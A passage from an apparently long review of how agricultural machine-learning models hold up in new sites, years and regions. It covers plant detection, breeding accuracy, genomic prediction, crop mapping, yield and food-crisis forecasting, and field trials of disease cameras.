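Kamangir and colleagues also measured how much the test pictures differed from the training pictures in brightness, contrast, sharpness, noise and the features that DINOv2 extracts. A programme could do this before labelling anything at a new site. The measure distinguished new genotypes, which were harmless, from the harder cases, but it was a poor predictor of the size of the loss. Moving from Kearney to Davis produced the third-largest difference among the ten flower tests but the smallest loss of any new year or site.

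### What synthetic images added

Labelling pictures for every new combination of genotype, site and year would be very expensive. Kamangir and colleagues therefore used Helios, a program that simulates plants and light in three dimensions, to render 1,000 labelled images of flowers and 1,000 of pods. Rendered images look too clean, so the researchers added camera flaws such as sensor noise, poor white balance and compression, and tuned them to bring the images' statistics closer to those of unlabelled field photographs. They also compared ordinary 8-bit images with a format that keeps the full range of brightness.

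Training on synthetic images alone was not enough. The flower score at Kearney rose from 2.6 with plain 8-bit images to only 22.8 with tuned images that had the full brightness range. Adding a few labelled pictures from Kearney helped much more. With one real picture, the pod score was 35.4 with synthetic images and 8.9 without them. With ten, the flower score was 56.4 with synthetic images and 42.9 without them.

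The paper reports that synthetic images plus five real ones "matched or exceeded the real-data baseline" at the new site. That baseline is the Davis network's score at Kearney, 51.7, which is about 25 points below the 76.3 it reached under familiar conditions. The method did less well with a new year. For 2022, its best scores with ten real images were 60.5 for flowers and 35.2 for pods, while networks trained on real images from 2023 scored 64.5 and 50.2.

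A breeding programme would also want to see synthetic images compared with a simpler method, which the study does not do. The programme would already have the labelled pictures from Davis and could add ten from Kearney, as Nogami and colleagues did with their vegetable fields. Synthetic images would be worth the effort if they gave better results than this.

### The breeder's equation

A detection score does not translate directly into better varieties. Breeders estimate progress with the breeder's equation, which Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, call the foundational application of quantitative genetics to crop improvement:

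R = i · r · σ_A

R is the response to selection, the average improvement from one cycle to the next. The selection intensity, i, is how far the average of the chosen lines is above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations of the values used to choose them. It is about 2.06 if the breeder keeps the best 5%. The accuracy, r, is the correlation between those values and the lines' true breeding values, the part of their merit that they pass on. σ_A is the standard deviation of the true breeding values. *Extending the breeder's equation to take aim at the target population* uses the same form for genomic prediction, with r as the accuracy of the predictions.

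Measurement errors affect r, and the effect depends on whether they are random. Even careful trials contain plenty of random error. *LSTM-attention-guided graph neural networks for integrated genotype–Environment modeling in maize yield prediction* describes maize data in which yields from plots of the same hybrid at the same site in the same year typically had a standard deviation of 0.93 tonnes per hectare, about a tenth of the average yield. Replication reduces this error because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out when plots are averaged.

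Suppose that the lines' true merit has a variance of 1, all of it heritable, and that each plot adds random error with a variance of 1. The average of four plots then has an error variance of 1/4, so

accuracy = 1 / √(1 + 1/4) = 0.89

repeatability = 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.80.

Repeatability, also called broad-sense heritability, is the share of the variance in line averages that comes from consistent differences between lines. Breeders can calculate it from the trial data, whereas accuracy depends on true values they cannot observe.

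Now suppose that the model undercounts pods on dark-leaved lines and overcounts them on pale ones. Each line carries the same error into all its plots, so averaging doesn't remove it. If this bias has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to true merit, then

accuracy = 1 / √(1 + 0.5 + 1/4) = 0.76

repeatability = (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 1/4) = 0.86.

Selection has become worse and the trial looks better, because the calculation treats every consistent difference between lines as genetic merit.

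| Plots per line | Accuracy, no bias | Accuracy, with bias | Repeatability, no bias | Repeatability, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

However many plots the breeder adds, accuracy with the biased model never exceeds 0.82, which an unbiased model reaches with two plots per line.

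With four plots and the best 5% selected, the true response falls from 1.84 to 1.56. If leaf colour is heritable, the next generation will also have paler leaves, and the gain measured with the same model will be 2.34. A third of that gain comes from overcounting plants. Programmes that shared the model would all shift towards pale leaves. This loss of diversity somewhat resembles what happens when many varieties depend on one resistance gene.

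The bias harms individual lines much more unevenly than the averages indicate. If all the errors are normally distributed, a line whose true merit is two standard deviations above the mean has a 63% chance of ranking in the top 5% without the bias and a 42% chance with it. If the line's leaves are dark enough to put its bias one standard deviation below average, the chance is about 4%.

### Errors that follow the genotype in real measurements

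In *Conventional and hyperspectral time-series imaging of maize lines*, Liang, Pandey and colleagues (2017) photographed 156 maize plants of 32 genotypes in a greenhouse, estimated each plant's weight from the number of plant pixels, and then cut and weighed most of the plants. Differences between genotypes accounted for 58% of the error in the estimates. The researchers note that plants of the same size can differ in density, for example because some have more stem and less leaf. This type of distribution shift is a concept shift between genotypes, because the same pixel count can correspond to different weights.

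The most accurate of four more elaborate methods raised the correlation with the measured weights to 0.958, but genotype still explained 63% of the remaining error. Breeders therefore can't rule out a bias from a high correlation alone.

These percentages are somewhat inflated, because with 31 genotypes and about four weighed plants of each, purely random error would produce a value of roughly 25% on the measure Liang and colleagues used. The bias was also small compared with the differences between these very varied lines, since a correlation of 0.958 leaves only about 8% of the variation in weight unexplained. The same bias would do more harm in comparisons of closely related candidates, whose true merit differs less.

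Measurement error varies with genetics in some datasets but hardly at all in others. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Trait Measurement Error on Quantitative Genetic Analysis*, cite a study of sorghum height in which image and manual measurements correlated at 0.96, yet genetic variation explained 27% to 59% of the variance in the error. In their own data on more than 600 pigs, the error in weights estimated by camera had almost no heritability. They analysed the absolute size of the error, so they could not distinguish a family whose weight the camera overestimated from one whose weight it underestimated by the same amount. But the heritability of body weight was nearly the same whether measured by camera or scale, which makes a large hidden bias less likely.

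Many studies report repeatability without testing whether a method's bias depends on genotype. *Application of unmanned aerial systems for high throughput phenotyping*, which compares ways of measuring wheat plots, treats repeatability as "a direct assessment of measurement error" because the plants and conditions are the same for every method. That holds only if a method's errors are unrelated to genotype. In *Image-based high-throughput phenotyping enables genetic analyses of pod morphological traits in mungbean*, the heritability of pod length across 372 genotypes was 0.91 from images and 0.81 from hand measurements. *High-throughput phenotyping of wheat ear surface area and ear density* likewise reports that genotype explained more of the variance in machine measurements than in manual ones. The machines were probably less noisy, but a bias that depends on genotype would also raise these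 figures.

### Predicting yield in a year the model has not seen

Genomic prediction models are trained on trial measurements, so these errors affect them too. They also face a harder form of distribution shift than a pod detector, which works from images of the new plant. A genomic model has to predict the plant's performance from data on its relatives and from records of other places and years.

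The largest public test uses maize trials by Genomes to Fields, a North American research initiative. In *Structured multimodal deep learning improves genomic prediction in future environments*, Potze, van Eeuwijk and Athanasiadis (2026) trained models on the 2014 to 2021 trials and predicted yields at 26 sites in 2022 for 43 familiar hybrids and 505 new ones. They compared a conventional linear model with SINN, their own set of neural networks, which predicts the effects of the genotype, the environment and their interaction separately and then adds them. They repeated the comparison on Chinese variety trials, with 2023 as the unseen year.

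The table gives correlations between predicted and measured yields, first over all plots together and then as the average of the correlations within each environment, meaning one site in one year.

| Test | Linear, overall | SINN, overall | Linear, within environments | SINN, within environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, all hybrids | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Familiar hybrids only | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
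| New hybrids only | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| China, all hybrids | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The overall figures overstate how useful both models are to a breeder. In the North American training data, differences between environments made up 59.5% of the variance in yield and differences between genotypes only 5.2%. A model can therefore score well by predicting which sites yield most, but a breeder choosing between hybrids needs the correlation within environments. On that measure, SINN is barely better than the linear model, and both do far worse on new hybrids than on familiar ones.

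*Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition to use this test. The team in second place out of 30 did not include genetic data in its model, although some of its environmental data had been prepared with limited genetic information. The organisers ranked teams by average error in tonnes per hectare, but they recommend correlation for future contests aimed at breeding. The next contest, described in *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition* (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026), used correlation. Teams had to predict 1,063 hybrids at 23 sites in 2024, and the highest average correlation won.

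In the breeder's equation, a drop in accuracy from 0.60 to 0.34 would cut the response per cycle by more than two fifths. True accuracies are higher than these correlations because the measured yields contain noise. Genomic prediction can still be worthwhile if it shortens the breeding cycle. *In pursuit of a better world* divides the response by the length of a cycle to get the annual gain, so a programme that halves both its accuracy and its cycle length makes the same gain.

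New environments are the main obstacle to predicting which hybrid will suit which site. When Potze and colleagues isolated the interaction between genotype and environment, their models predicted it as well for new genotypes as for familiar ones, provided that the environments were in the training data. When both the genotypes and the environments were new, the correlation was only 0.07, while noise in the data would have limited even a perfect model to about 0.51. The training set contained more than 120,000 plots but only 212 environments, and more plots in the same environment do not add new growing conditions. The researchers suggest that trials with more sites and fewer genotypes at each might suit such models better.

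Even these results may overstate how well models will predict next season. *Regression approaches for modelling genotype-environment interaction and making predictions into unseen environments* (2025) argues that tests on a left-out environment usually give the model that environment's observed weather. Breeders choosing lines in winter don't know next summer's rainfall. The Genomes to Fields contests also supplied weather data for the test season, so their scores measure prediction with the weather known. A more realistic test would use only what breeders know about the location in advance.

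The effect of an unseen year on prediction accuracy varies by trait. In *Genomic prediction for grain yield and biotic stress resistance in field pea*, accuracy for yield fell from 0.56 in a random split to between 0.33 and 0.38 in a leave-one-year-out test. For resistance to bean leafroll virus, it rose from 0.42 in the random split to between 0.49 and 0.53 with a year left out. *UAV remote sensing for yield prediction in staple crops*, a review of 70 studies, lists limited transfer between years and regions among the major bottlenecks for drone-based yield prediction.

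### Catching a wrong selection

The most direct protection against a genotype-dependent bias is to measure some plots by hand in each group of genotypes, such as dark-leaved and pale-leaved lines, and compare the model's errors. If the average error differs between groups, the programme can subtract each group's average from the model's estimates. In the worked example, suppose the bias is the same for every line in a group, and the programme checks ten plots per group, with a random error variance of 1 for each comparison. The correction replaces a bias variance of 0.5 with an error variance of 0.1, and accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.86. If half of the bias variance is between lines of the same group, accuracy reaches only 0.79. The programme also has to choose the right groups, and the bias may depend on something other than leaf colour. *Evaluating UAV-based phenotyping strategies for Megathyrsus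 maximus* predicts that models will reduce fieldwork in later cycles once a programme has validated them, but each new set of parents is a reason to repeat the check.

Running trials at several sites dilutes errors specific to one site, such as misreading a line at Davis because of the light there, but doesn't correct errors a model makes everywhere, such as undercounting dark-leaved lines. More sites also help with training, and Kamangir and colleagues advise programmes with a limited labelling budget to cover more places and years before more genotypes. Their scores support this, though they did not compare the two strategies using the same number of pictures.

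Late-stage yield trials provide an independent check, because harvesters weigh the grain instead of counting pods in pictures. A pale-leaved line that advanced on an inflated count will yield less than expected, and the programme will drop it after losing some money and a few years. The trials cannot correct the opposite error, because a good line that the model rejected earlier never reaches them. Official variety tests, which have their own checks on digital measurements, come later and include only the lines still in the programme.

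None of these studies documents a breeding programme that kept or discarded the wrong line because of a model's error. They measure detection, correlation or heritability, not the outcomes of individual selections. *Sparse phenotyping for wheat grain yield enabled by multiomics prediction*, which covers a single site and season, leaves the effect on realised genetic gain to future work. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, because breeders seldom see a discarded line again.

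A programme could look for such mistakes by keeping seed of rejected lines and growing some of them again. Excellent lines are rare among the rejects, so a small random sample might contain none. Comparing rejected dark-leaved and pale-leaved lines that the model scored similarly would take fewer plots. If the dark-leaved lines yield more on average when their grain is harvested and weighed, the model has probably been scoring them too low.

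## Crop maps and harvest forecasts tested on unseen years and regions

Like genomic prediction models, models that map crops or forecast harvests learn from past seasons, but their users need answers about the current one. Their errors also have wider effects, because one figure for a country's wheat harvest can influence imports, prices and food aid.

A crop map labels each small square of ground, often 10 to 30 metres across, as wheat, maize, forest or something else. Many crops look alike in any given week, so models usually compare satellite pictures from several dates. Winter wheat, for example, turns green and ripens well before maize. Developers train the models on fields whose crop they already know, often from farmers' declarations to the government. Yield models learn how past harvests in each county or district varied with weather, greenness measured from space or earlier yields,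 then estimate the yield for a new season.

*SwissCrop25* (Lauber, Turkoglu and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments use annual crop maps for statistics, subsidy checks and carbon accounting, while insurers, commodity markets and food-security agencies want maps before harvest. Yield forecasts help farmers decide how much fertiliser to buy, and help ministries and grain buyers plan storage and imports.

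### How the split changes the score

A leave-one-year-out test trains a model on every year but one, scores it on the missing year, and repeats this for each year. The result can differ greatly from that of a random split. In *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*, Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict wheat and maize yields from temperature, pesticide use and soil data. With a random split of their 414 rows, the best model looked almost perfect. They then noticed that the table held only 46 separate harvests. The temperature file had nine readings for each year, so joining it to the yield file had produced nine rows for every harvest. The random split put copies of the same harvest in both the training and the test data, a form of the leakage that also inflates scores on disease images.

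The table shows R² for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and for a straight line fitted to each crop's past yields. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average yield, and negative for worse ones.

| Model and data | Random split | One year left out | Trained on earlier years only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 414 rows with copies | 0.994 | −0.20 | not tested |
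| XGBoost, 46 separate harvests | 0.54 | 0.24 | −0.40 |
| Straight line, 46 separate harvests | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Removing the copies cuts the random-split score from 0.994 to 0.54. The lower score is probably still somewhat inflated, because wheat and maize in the same year share one national temperature and one pesticide figure, so a training row for one crop gives a clue to the other.

The straight line beats XGBoost in every fair comparison because yields in Pakistan rose steadily and XGBoost did not have the year among its inputs. When Asif and colleagues added the year, a random forest (another combination of decision trees) beat the line in the leave-one-year-out test, with a typical error of 0.14 tonnes per hectare against 0.24. But that test lets a model use data from later years, for example estimating 2005 yields from those of 2004 and 2006. When they trained only on earlier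 years, as a real forecaster must, the forest no longer beat the line, with an error of 0.33 against 0.32.

Recorded pesticide use fell by exactly 989.2 tonnes every year from 2001 to 2013, so a model could use it to identify the year. Adding this data also seemed to improve the forecasts, but pesticide data from a longer table by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization brought no reliable gain.

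Random splits do not always make a model look more accurate than splits by season do. For wheat yields from 36 Punjab districts over 13 seasons, predicting each district's average gave an error of 0.26 tonnes per hectare with either split. Differences between districts accounted for 85% of the variation in yield, and differences between seasons for only 7%. As with the maize yields in the breeding trials, a model can score well just by learning which places yield most.

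A forecast therefore needs a simple baseline for comparison as well as a proper split between training and test data. *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting* (2026), a study of Brazilian soybeans, uses the mean of the previous five national yields as its baseline, which anyone can calculate before sowing. Models often beat such baselines by only a modest margin. *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting* (2026) compares methods on 63 combinations of country and crop. Data-driven models had lower errors than the baselines in 72% of the countries growing maize and 78% of those growing wheat, with median error reductions of 8.8% and 11.9%. Year-to-year swings in yield remained difficult to predict.

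### A crop classifier on three continents

Prithvi, from NASA and IBM, is a foundation model, meaning that it first learned general features from a large archive of unlabelled satellite images. Its developers then trained a version on about 5,000 labelled samples from the United States to sort land into 13 classes, using three images from different dates. Anyone can download this version. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) ran it without retraining at 37 sites in 12 countries.

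| Region | Sites | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The safest reading is that the model performs much worse outside the United States, by an amount that depends on the score and the reference map. The paper describes accuracy as falling with distance from the training data, but geographic distance can't explain the results, since Canada scores below South America and Europe ranks second on macro-F1. Each region also has its own reference map, with its own crop classes and errors, and the European map is only about 80% accurate.

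The researchers then tested the effect of season separately from that of place. At each of eight sites, they ran the model twice for the same year, once on images from the local growing season and once on images from outside it. Accuracy was lower on the out-of-season images at all eight sites. The table shows the results for four of them, along with the model's average confidence.

| Site | Accuracy, in season | Accuracy, off season | Confidence, in season | Confidence, off season |
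|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Confidence also fell everywhere, but usually by far less than accuracy. At Kearney, the expected calibration error rose from 0.4 to 40 percentage points. The model labeled 39% of the scene there as "other", up from under 1%, with an average confidence of 0.77, and nearly all of those labels were wrong. Across the eight off-season maps, the model was wrong with a confidence of at least 0.50 on 12% to 51% of the scene. A grain buyer who received only the map and its confidence scores would have had little reason to doubt the map.

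Kolluru and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo dropout as another warning signal. The user runs the model many times, switching off random parts of it in each run, and measures how widely the averaged answer spreads over the classes. This spread rose off season at all eight sites, but it would be hard to set a cut-off for an alarm because the spread differs so much between sites. The off-season map of Kearney was 36% accurate and had a spread of 0.76, while the in-season map of Wichita Falls in Texas was 69% accurate and had a spread of 1.05. A cut-off low enough to flag the Kearney map would also reject the more accurate Wichita Falls map. Comparing a site's spread with that of its own earlier maps might work, if the user has them.

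The paper concludes that bad timing explains a substantial part of the decline in accuracy between continents. The paired maps show that bad timing can lower accuracy that much, but they don't measure how much it contributed at the other 29 sites. In Romania, even the well-timed map was only 43% accurate.

Users can correct the timing of the images. Accuracy was highest, at about 0.60, with images 75 days apart, and fell to 0.49 with images 15 days apart. But three images at the best spacing cover 150 days, so the most accurate map may be ready too late for a buyer who needs it in midsummer. Merging the 13 classes into 10 raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points. However, merging classes can never lower accuracy, and a map that combines sorghum with "other" is not useful to someone buying sorghum.

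### A warm winter in Switzerland

Even in one country, crops can be at different stages of growth on the same date in different years. Lauber and colleagues built SwissCrop25 from satellite images, daily temperatures and crop declarations for all of Switzerland from 2019 to 2025. They left out each year from 2021 to 2025 in turn and tested three models on 65 crop classes, including several kinds of meadow.

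The table shows the results for TSViT, the model that was best at recognising rare crops. The overlap score is the area that the map and the declarations both assign to a crop, divided by the area that either assigns to it, averaged over all crops. All figures are percentages, except the calibration error, which is in percentage points.

| Year left out | Accuracy | Overlap score | Calibration error |
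|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 76.9 | 46.6 | 2.36 |
| 2022 | 78.7 | 50.0 | 0.13 |
| 2023 | 77.0 | 47.9 | 1.71 |
| 2024 | 75.3 | 44.6 | 2.48 |
| 2025 | 77.6 | 51.3 | 2.60 |

The worst year was 2024, when an unusually warm winter made crops develop early. The drop in performance was moderate, far smaller than the collapse at Urbana. Calibration error was higher than in 2022 or 2023, but it was slightly higher still in 2025, the year with the best overlap score, so it did not identify 2024 as the worst year. The calibration figures also include forest, water and buildings, so they may hide larger errors on crops.

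These results already include a correction for early growth. The researchers add up each day's mean temperature above 0 °C from 1 January, so a day at 8 °C adds 8 units. By 1 April 2024 the total was 53% above normal. They choose images at equal steps in this total instead of at equal time intervals, and give the model the total for each image in place of the date. A wheat field that has received 600 units is at a similar stage of growth whether it reaches that total in March or April.

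TSViT's average overlap score rose from 36.0 with calendar dates to 37.4 with the new choice of images, and to 48.1 when the model also received the warmth totals. A second model, U-TAE, gained only about one point from both steps together, so the benefit depends heavily on the model's design. 2024 remained the hardest year under every version, so early growth can explain only part of the problem.

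### Stable maps in Maine

*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* by Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) reports far smaller losses between years. They used AlphaEarth, a foundation model that condenses a year of satellite observations into 64 numbers (an embedding) for each 10-metre square. They then trained a random forest on these numbers to separate cropland from other land in Maine. The version trained on 2023 data was between 92.5% and 93.8% accurate in every year from 2018 to 2023.

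Labelling everything as "not cropland" would score about 82% on the 2023 test. The model did much better, finding 86% of the cropland. But the task is much easier than the Swiss one, because telling a field from a forest rarely requires knowing the crop's growth stage, while telling rye from wheat often does. The Prithvi test is consistent with this. Off season, F1 scores for crops fell to between 12% and 19% of their in-season values, while scores for land-cover classes such as open water stayed at 66% to 93%.

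The yearly summary also removes the choice of dates that ruined the Prithvi maps, but the embedding for a year is complete only when the year is over, which is too late for a harvest forecast. Mughees and colleagues also note that *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026), which tested the same embeddings on yields, tillage and cover crops, found them rather insensitive to changes over time. Embeddings that barely change from year to year make a model stable, but they may also miss a real change in the fields. None of the six years in Maine is known to have been as unusual for crops as 2024 was in Switzerland.

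Moving the model to a new place hurt its performance more than moving it to a new year. The yearly tests reused the same 20 patches of land. In a separate block of southern Maine, still in 2023, the model found only 74% of the cropland. Some of the cropland it missed may have been mislabeled in the official reference map, because the model's labels matched those of two human interpreters at 95.3% of 385 points in that block, compared with 91.7% for the official map.

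Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, collected 300,000 samples from eight countries and found that a small network working directly on the sequence of satellite measurements transferred better between countries than foundation-model embeddings. Stretching and shifting the growing season in the training data improved results by up to seven percentage points when those data were not very diverse. Local labels remain the most reliable remedy. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, estimate that reliable training from scratch takes roughly 3,000 local samples per class within one satellite scene in the American Corn Belt. With fewer, they recommend retraining an existing model on the local samples or, if the regions grow similar crops, adapting it with unlabelled local images.

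### Yield forecasts in a drought

The 2012 drought cut average US corn yields by about 13%. Gupta, Ming and Mohler (2026), in *Evaluating and improving crop-yield forecasting methods during extreme drought*, trained models on weather and county yields from 1980 to 2011 and tested them on 2012. The most accurate was VITA, a neural network that learns patterns in weather records before learning to predict yields. Its typical error (root mean square) was 27.1 bushels per acre, compared with 20.0 in 2013, a normal year. Lasso, a simple linear method, had errors of 31.4 in 2012 and 23.9 in 2013.

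When the researchers instead trained the linear method on 80% of the 2012 data and tested it on the rest, its error was only 19.0 bushels. A random split across counties would therefore have understated the error by about 12 bushels, because the training data would include drought-year yields from neighbouring counties, which no forecaster has before the harvest.

R² also hides the loss of accuracy in the 2012 drought. The linear method's R² was 0.41 in the drought and 0.40 in the normal year, although its error was almost a third larger in the drought. This is because R² measures error relative to the spread in yields, and yields differed much more between counties in 2012.

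A grain trader cares most about the national total, in which errors from different counties can cancel out. Averaged over counties in 2012, the error was about 3 bushels for the linear method, 4 for VITA and 19 for a random forest. The decision trees in a random forest cannot predict beyond the range of their training data, so they treat a record drought like the worst one in that data. The linear method's average error rose to 15 bushels in 2013, so the error in the total is not always largest in an unusual year.

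*VITA* (Hasan, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2025) reports better results from a test on the five years between 2000 and 2018 in which yields departed most from the recent average. The model's error for corn was 16.3 bushels per acre, against 27.7 for a regression modelled on the US Department of Agriculture's method. For soybeans, it was 5.0 against 7.0. The five years include record harvests as well as droughts, so the average error reveals little about performance in the worst year. The two studies also use different counties and weather data, so the gap between 16.3 and 27.1 has several possible causes.

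Like the Genomes to Fields contests, both tests supply the weather for the test season, so they don't show what a buyer could have predicted in June. Their yield data end in 2018, so they do not cover the floods of 2019, which kept American farmers from planting 19.4 million acres. Even perfect estimates of yield per acre would not include that loss, because nobody harvested those acres.

### Why the important years are missing from the data

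A county yield dataset, like the maize trials, can have many rows but few distinct growing conditions. Gupta and colleagues had records from up to 1,413 counties but identified only four extreme years before 2012. Giving those years extra weight did not solve the problem, and with all the weather variables included, it raised one method's error from 31.7 to 32.4 bushels.

If each year has an independent 5% chance of a severe drought, the chance that a record contains no such drought is 0.95 to the power of its length in years. That is 21% for 30 years, 46% for 15 years and 70% for 7 years, the length of the Swiss dataset. Severe droughts are just as rare among test years, so most leave-one-year-out averages describe ordinary years, when a five-year mean would have served a ministry fairly well. The result for the worst year is more useful for planning reserves, though a single year is weak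 evidence about the next drought. Generalization to new regions and years remains a gap in yield research generally, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Climate-Aware Crop Yield Prediction with Earth Observation Data* (2025).

### Forecasts of food crises

Food-aid planners need to know where people will go hungry, which depends on prices and conflict as well as harvests. Two monitoring systems, the IPC and FEWS NET, classify areas on a scale from 1 (minimal food insecurity) to 5 (famine), with 3 or above counting as a crisis. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026), Machefer, Ronco and colleagues trained models on data from 80 countries to forecast these classifications three, six and nine months ahead. They always tested the models on months after those in the training data.

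Their baseline repeats an area's latest classification, which is hard to beat because many crises last for years. The best model, TabPFN, beat it significantly under both systems. Under FEWS NET, a second model beat it significantly only in areas whose status had changed at some point. The comparison somewhat favours the models, since it scores probabilities and the baseline can only answer yes or no.

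The models could not reliably forecast emergencies (phase 4 or above) or escalations, in which an area enters a crisis or an existing crisis deepens. Such cases made up less than 5% of the data in half the test periods. Forecasting them would add most to what aid agencies already know.

Differences in how common crises are also distort comparisons between countries. The researchers' main score measures how well a model ranks crisis areas above the others, and random ranking earns a score equal to the share of cases that are crises. For Afghanistan, the model scored 0.96 on IPC data, where 91% of cases were crises, and 0.40 on FEWS NET data, where 29% were. It therefore improved on random ranking by 11 points on the FEWS NET data, despite the lower score, and by 6 points on the IPC data.

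Some systems already issue forecasts based on much thinner evidence. Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, describes a company's weekly forecasts for 43 countries. Pedersen checked the system on four past emergencies, and it gave its highest alert in all four. He calls these "in-sample sanity checks only", and because they covered only emergencies, they could not reveal false alarms. Pedersen archives each new forecast with its date so that others can compare it with what happened 90 days later.

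### From forecast to decision

A forecast affects supply only if someone acts on it in time. A ministry that expects a poor harvest can order imports before prices rise, and a grain buyer who expects a large one can rent storage. Planning harvest crews and dryers requires a forecast of when the crop will ripen, which isn't tested by scoring yield predictions. An insurer may base payouts on a model's estimate of losses, so an error can leave farmers without money in the year they need it, as happened in Malawi's 2016 drought.

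Deciding whether to send aid early means weighing risk, harm and cost, as with spraying, so the forecast probabilities have to be well calibrated. Early aid also needs funding, and Machefer and colleagues note that schemes for acting before a crisis received only 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2025.

Even an accurate forecast may be a poor guide to what kind of help to send. In the same study, the level of local food prices was the most influential input to the forecasts, yet it had no detectable effect of its own on the risk of crisis three months later. Conflict outbreaks contributed little to the forecasts but raised that risk by about 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the data source. These estimates are only moderately robust to factors the researchers did not measure.

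All these tests score forecasts against harvests, reference maps or crisis classifications. They do not measure whether a ministry with a better forecast imports closer to the right amount, whether less grain spoils for lack of storage, or whether aid arrives sooner. An agency could start to find out by writing down its plans before it sees a forecast, recording what it changes afterwards, and comparing the original and revised plans with the harvest.

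## Field trials and monitoring of tools in use

Unlike tests on datasets, field trials can measure what people do with a tool and what happens to the crop, but some cover more of this than others. Studies of disease cameras have mostly counted diseased leaves, sprayer trials measure surviving weeds and grain weight, and evaluations of farm chatbots grade the text of the answers.

### A disease camera in three working fields

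In 2021, Polder, Blok and colleagues tested a camera with a built-in processor in a commercial vineyard in Italy, an apple orchard in Spain and a carrot field in France (*A Smart Camera With Integrated Deep Learning Processing for Disease Detection*). They mounted it on a trolley that a tractor can pull at up to 5 km/h and collected about 255,000 pictures over 22 working days. The European Union's research programme paid for the work.

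The detection network had been trained on pictures taken in 2019 and 2020 with other cameras, including phones, and under other growing conditions. The researchers then retrained it on pictures from the 2021 season and tested both versions on the same set of new pictures, in which crop experts had marked the diseased leaves.

| Disease | Diseased leaves in the test | Leaves found, before retraining | Leaves found, after | Correct alarms, before | Correct alarms, after |
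|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downy mildew on grapes | 105 | 44.8% | 58.1% | 28.5% | 77.2% |
| Scab on apples | 134 | 4.5% | 44.8% | 7.1% | 45.5% |
| Alternaria blight on carrots | 178 | 5.1% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 47.9% |

An early project page from Wageningen University & Research, *Computer learns to recognize diseases in grape, apple and carrot*, gave an accuracy of around 90% for downy mildew and called it promising. Accuracy is a different measure from the share of infected leaves detected, but a grower who read that figure would hardly have expected the camera to miss more than half of the infected leaves.

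In the orchard, the network detected only six of the 134 diseased leaves, even with a confidence threshold of 5%. The copper sulphate coating that protected the trees against scab contributed to this failure, because it reflects sunlight and did not appear in the training pictures. The scores after retraining are close to a best case, because the new training pictures came from the same fields and season as the test.

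Polder and colleagues point out that a nozzle covers far more than one leaf, so a sprayer can treat a patch if the camera detects any diseased leaf in it. If the network has a 45% chance of finding each diseased leaf, independently of the others, it detects 95% of patches with five diseased leaves. If the chance per leaf is 5%, it detects 23% of those patches. The real figures would be lower, since glare and blur tend to hide neighbouring leaves together. False alarms also add up, and before retraining, the carrot network raised 238 of them for nine correct detections.

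The harm from a missed patch depends on what the sprayer does where the camera finds nothing. The system could apply 80% of the full rate there, which still gives a missed patch most of the fungicide but saves the grower at most a fifth of it. It could instead close the nozzles, which could save much more but would leave a missed patch untreated. The researchers did not measure fungicide use, disease control or yield, and they recommend testing the camera as part of the whole spraying system.

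### Compared with a farmer, an extension worker or a dealer

An early test compared PlantVillage Nuru, a phone app from Penn State University and its partners, with the people who usually diagnose crops. In 2020, Latifa Mrisho and colleagues reported that the app identified cassava diseases in East Africa with 65% accuracy. Agricultural extension workers, who advise farmers on behalf of governments or charities, scored 40% to 58%, and farmers scored 18% to 31%. Checking six leaves per plant raised the app's accuracy to between 74% and 88%. These results are old and cover only one crop, but extension workers and farmers are the right comparison for a farmer who has no access to a plant pathologist.

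A fuller comparison would also count the costs. The table below extends the first section's example of 1,000 fields to a year when 30% of fields are diseased. It also adds a farmer with no adviser, who never sprays, and a pesticide dealer who recommends spraying every field. As before, both tools clear 90% of healthy fields.

| Source of advice | Total cost, 5% of fields diseased | Total cost, 30% of fields diseased |
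|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Dealer | 44,000 | 64,000 |
| Tool with 90% sensitivity | 11,200 | 47,200 |
| Tool with 50% sensitivity | 16,800 | 80,800 |

In the ordinary year, even the weaker tool does better than both the dealer's advice and no advice. In the outbreak year, it still does much better than no advice, but worse than the dealer's advice. A trial that ran for one ordinary season would therefore favour the weaker tool over the dealer and would not show that the order reverses in an outbreak. The totals leave out the harm that needless spraying does to health and wildlife and its contribution to fungicide resistance, which count against the dealer in both years.

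### The sensitivity setting on a spot sprayer

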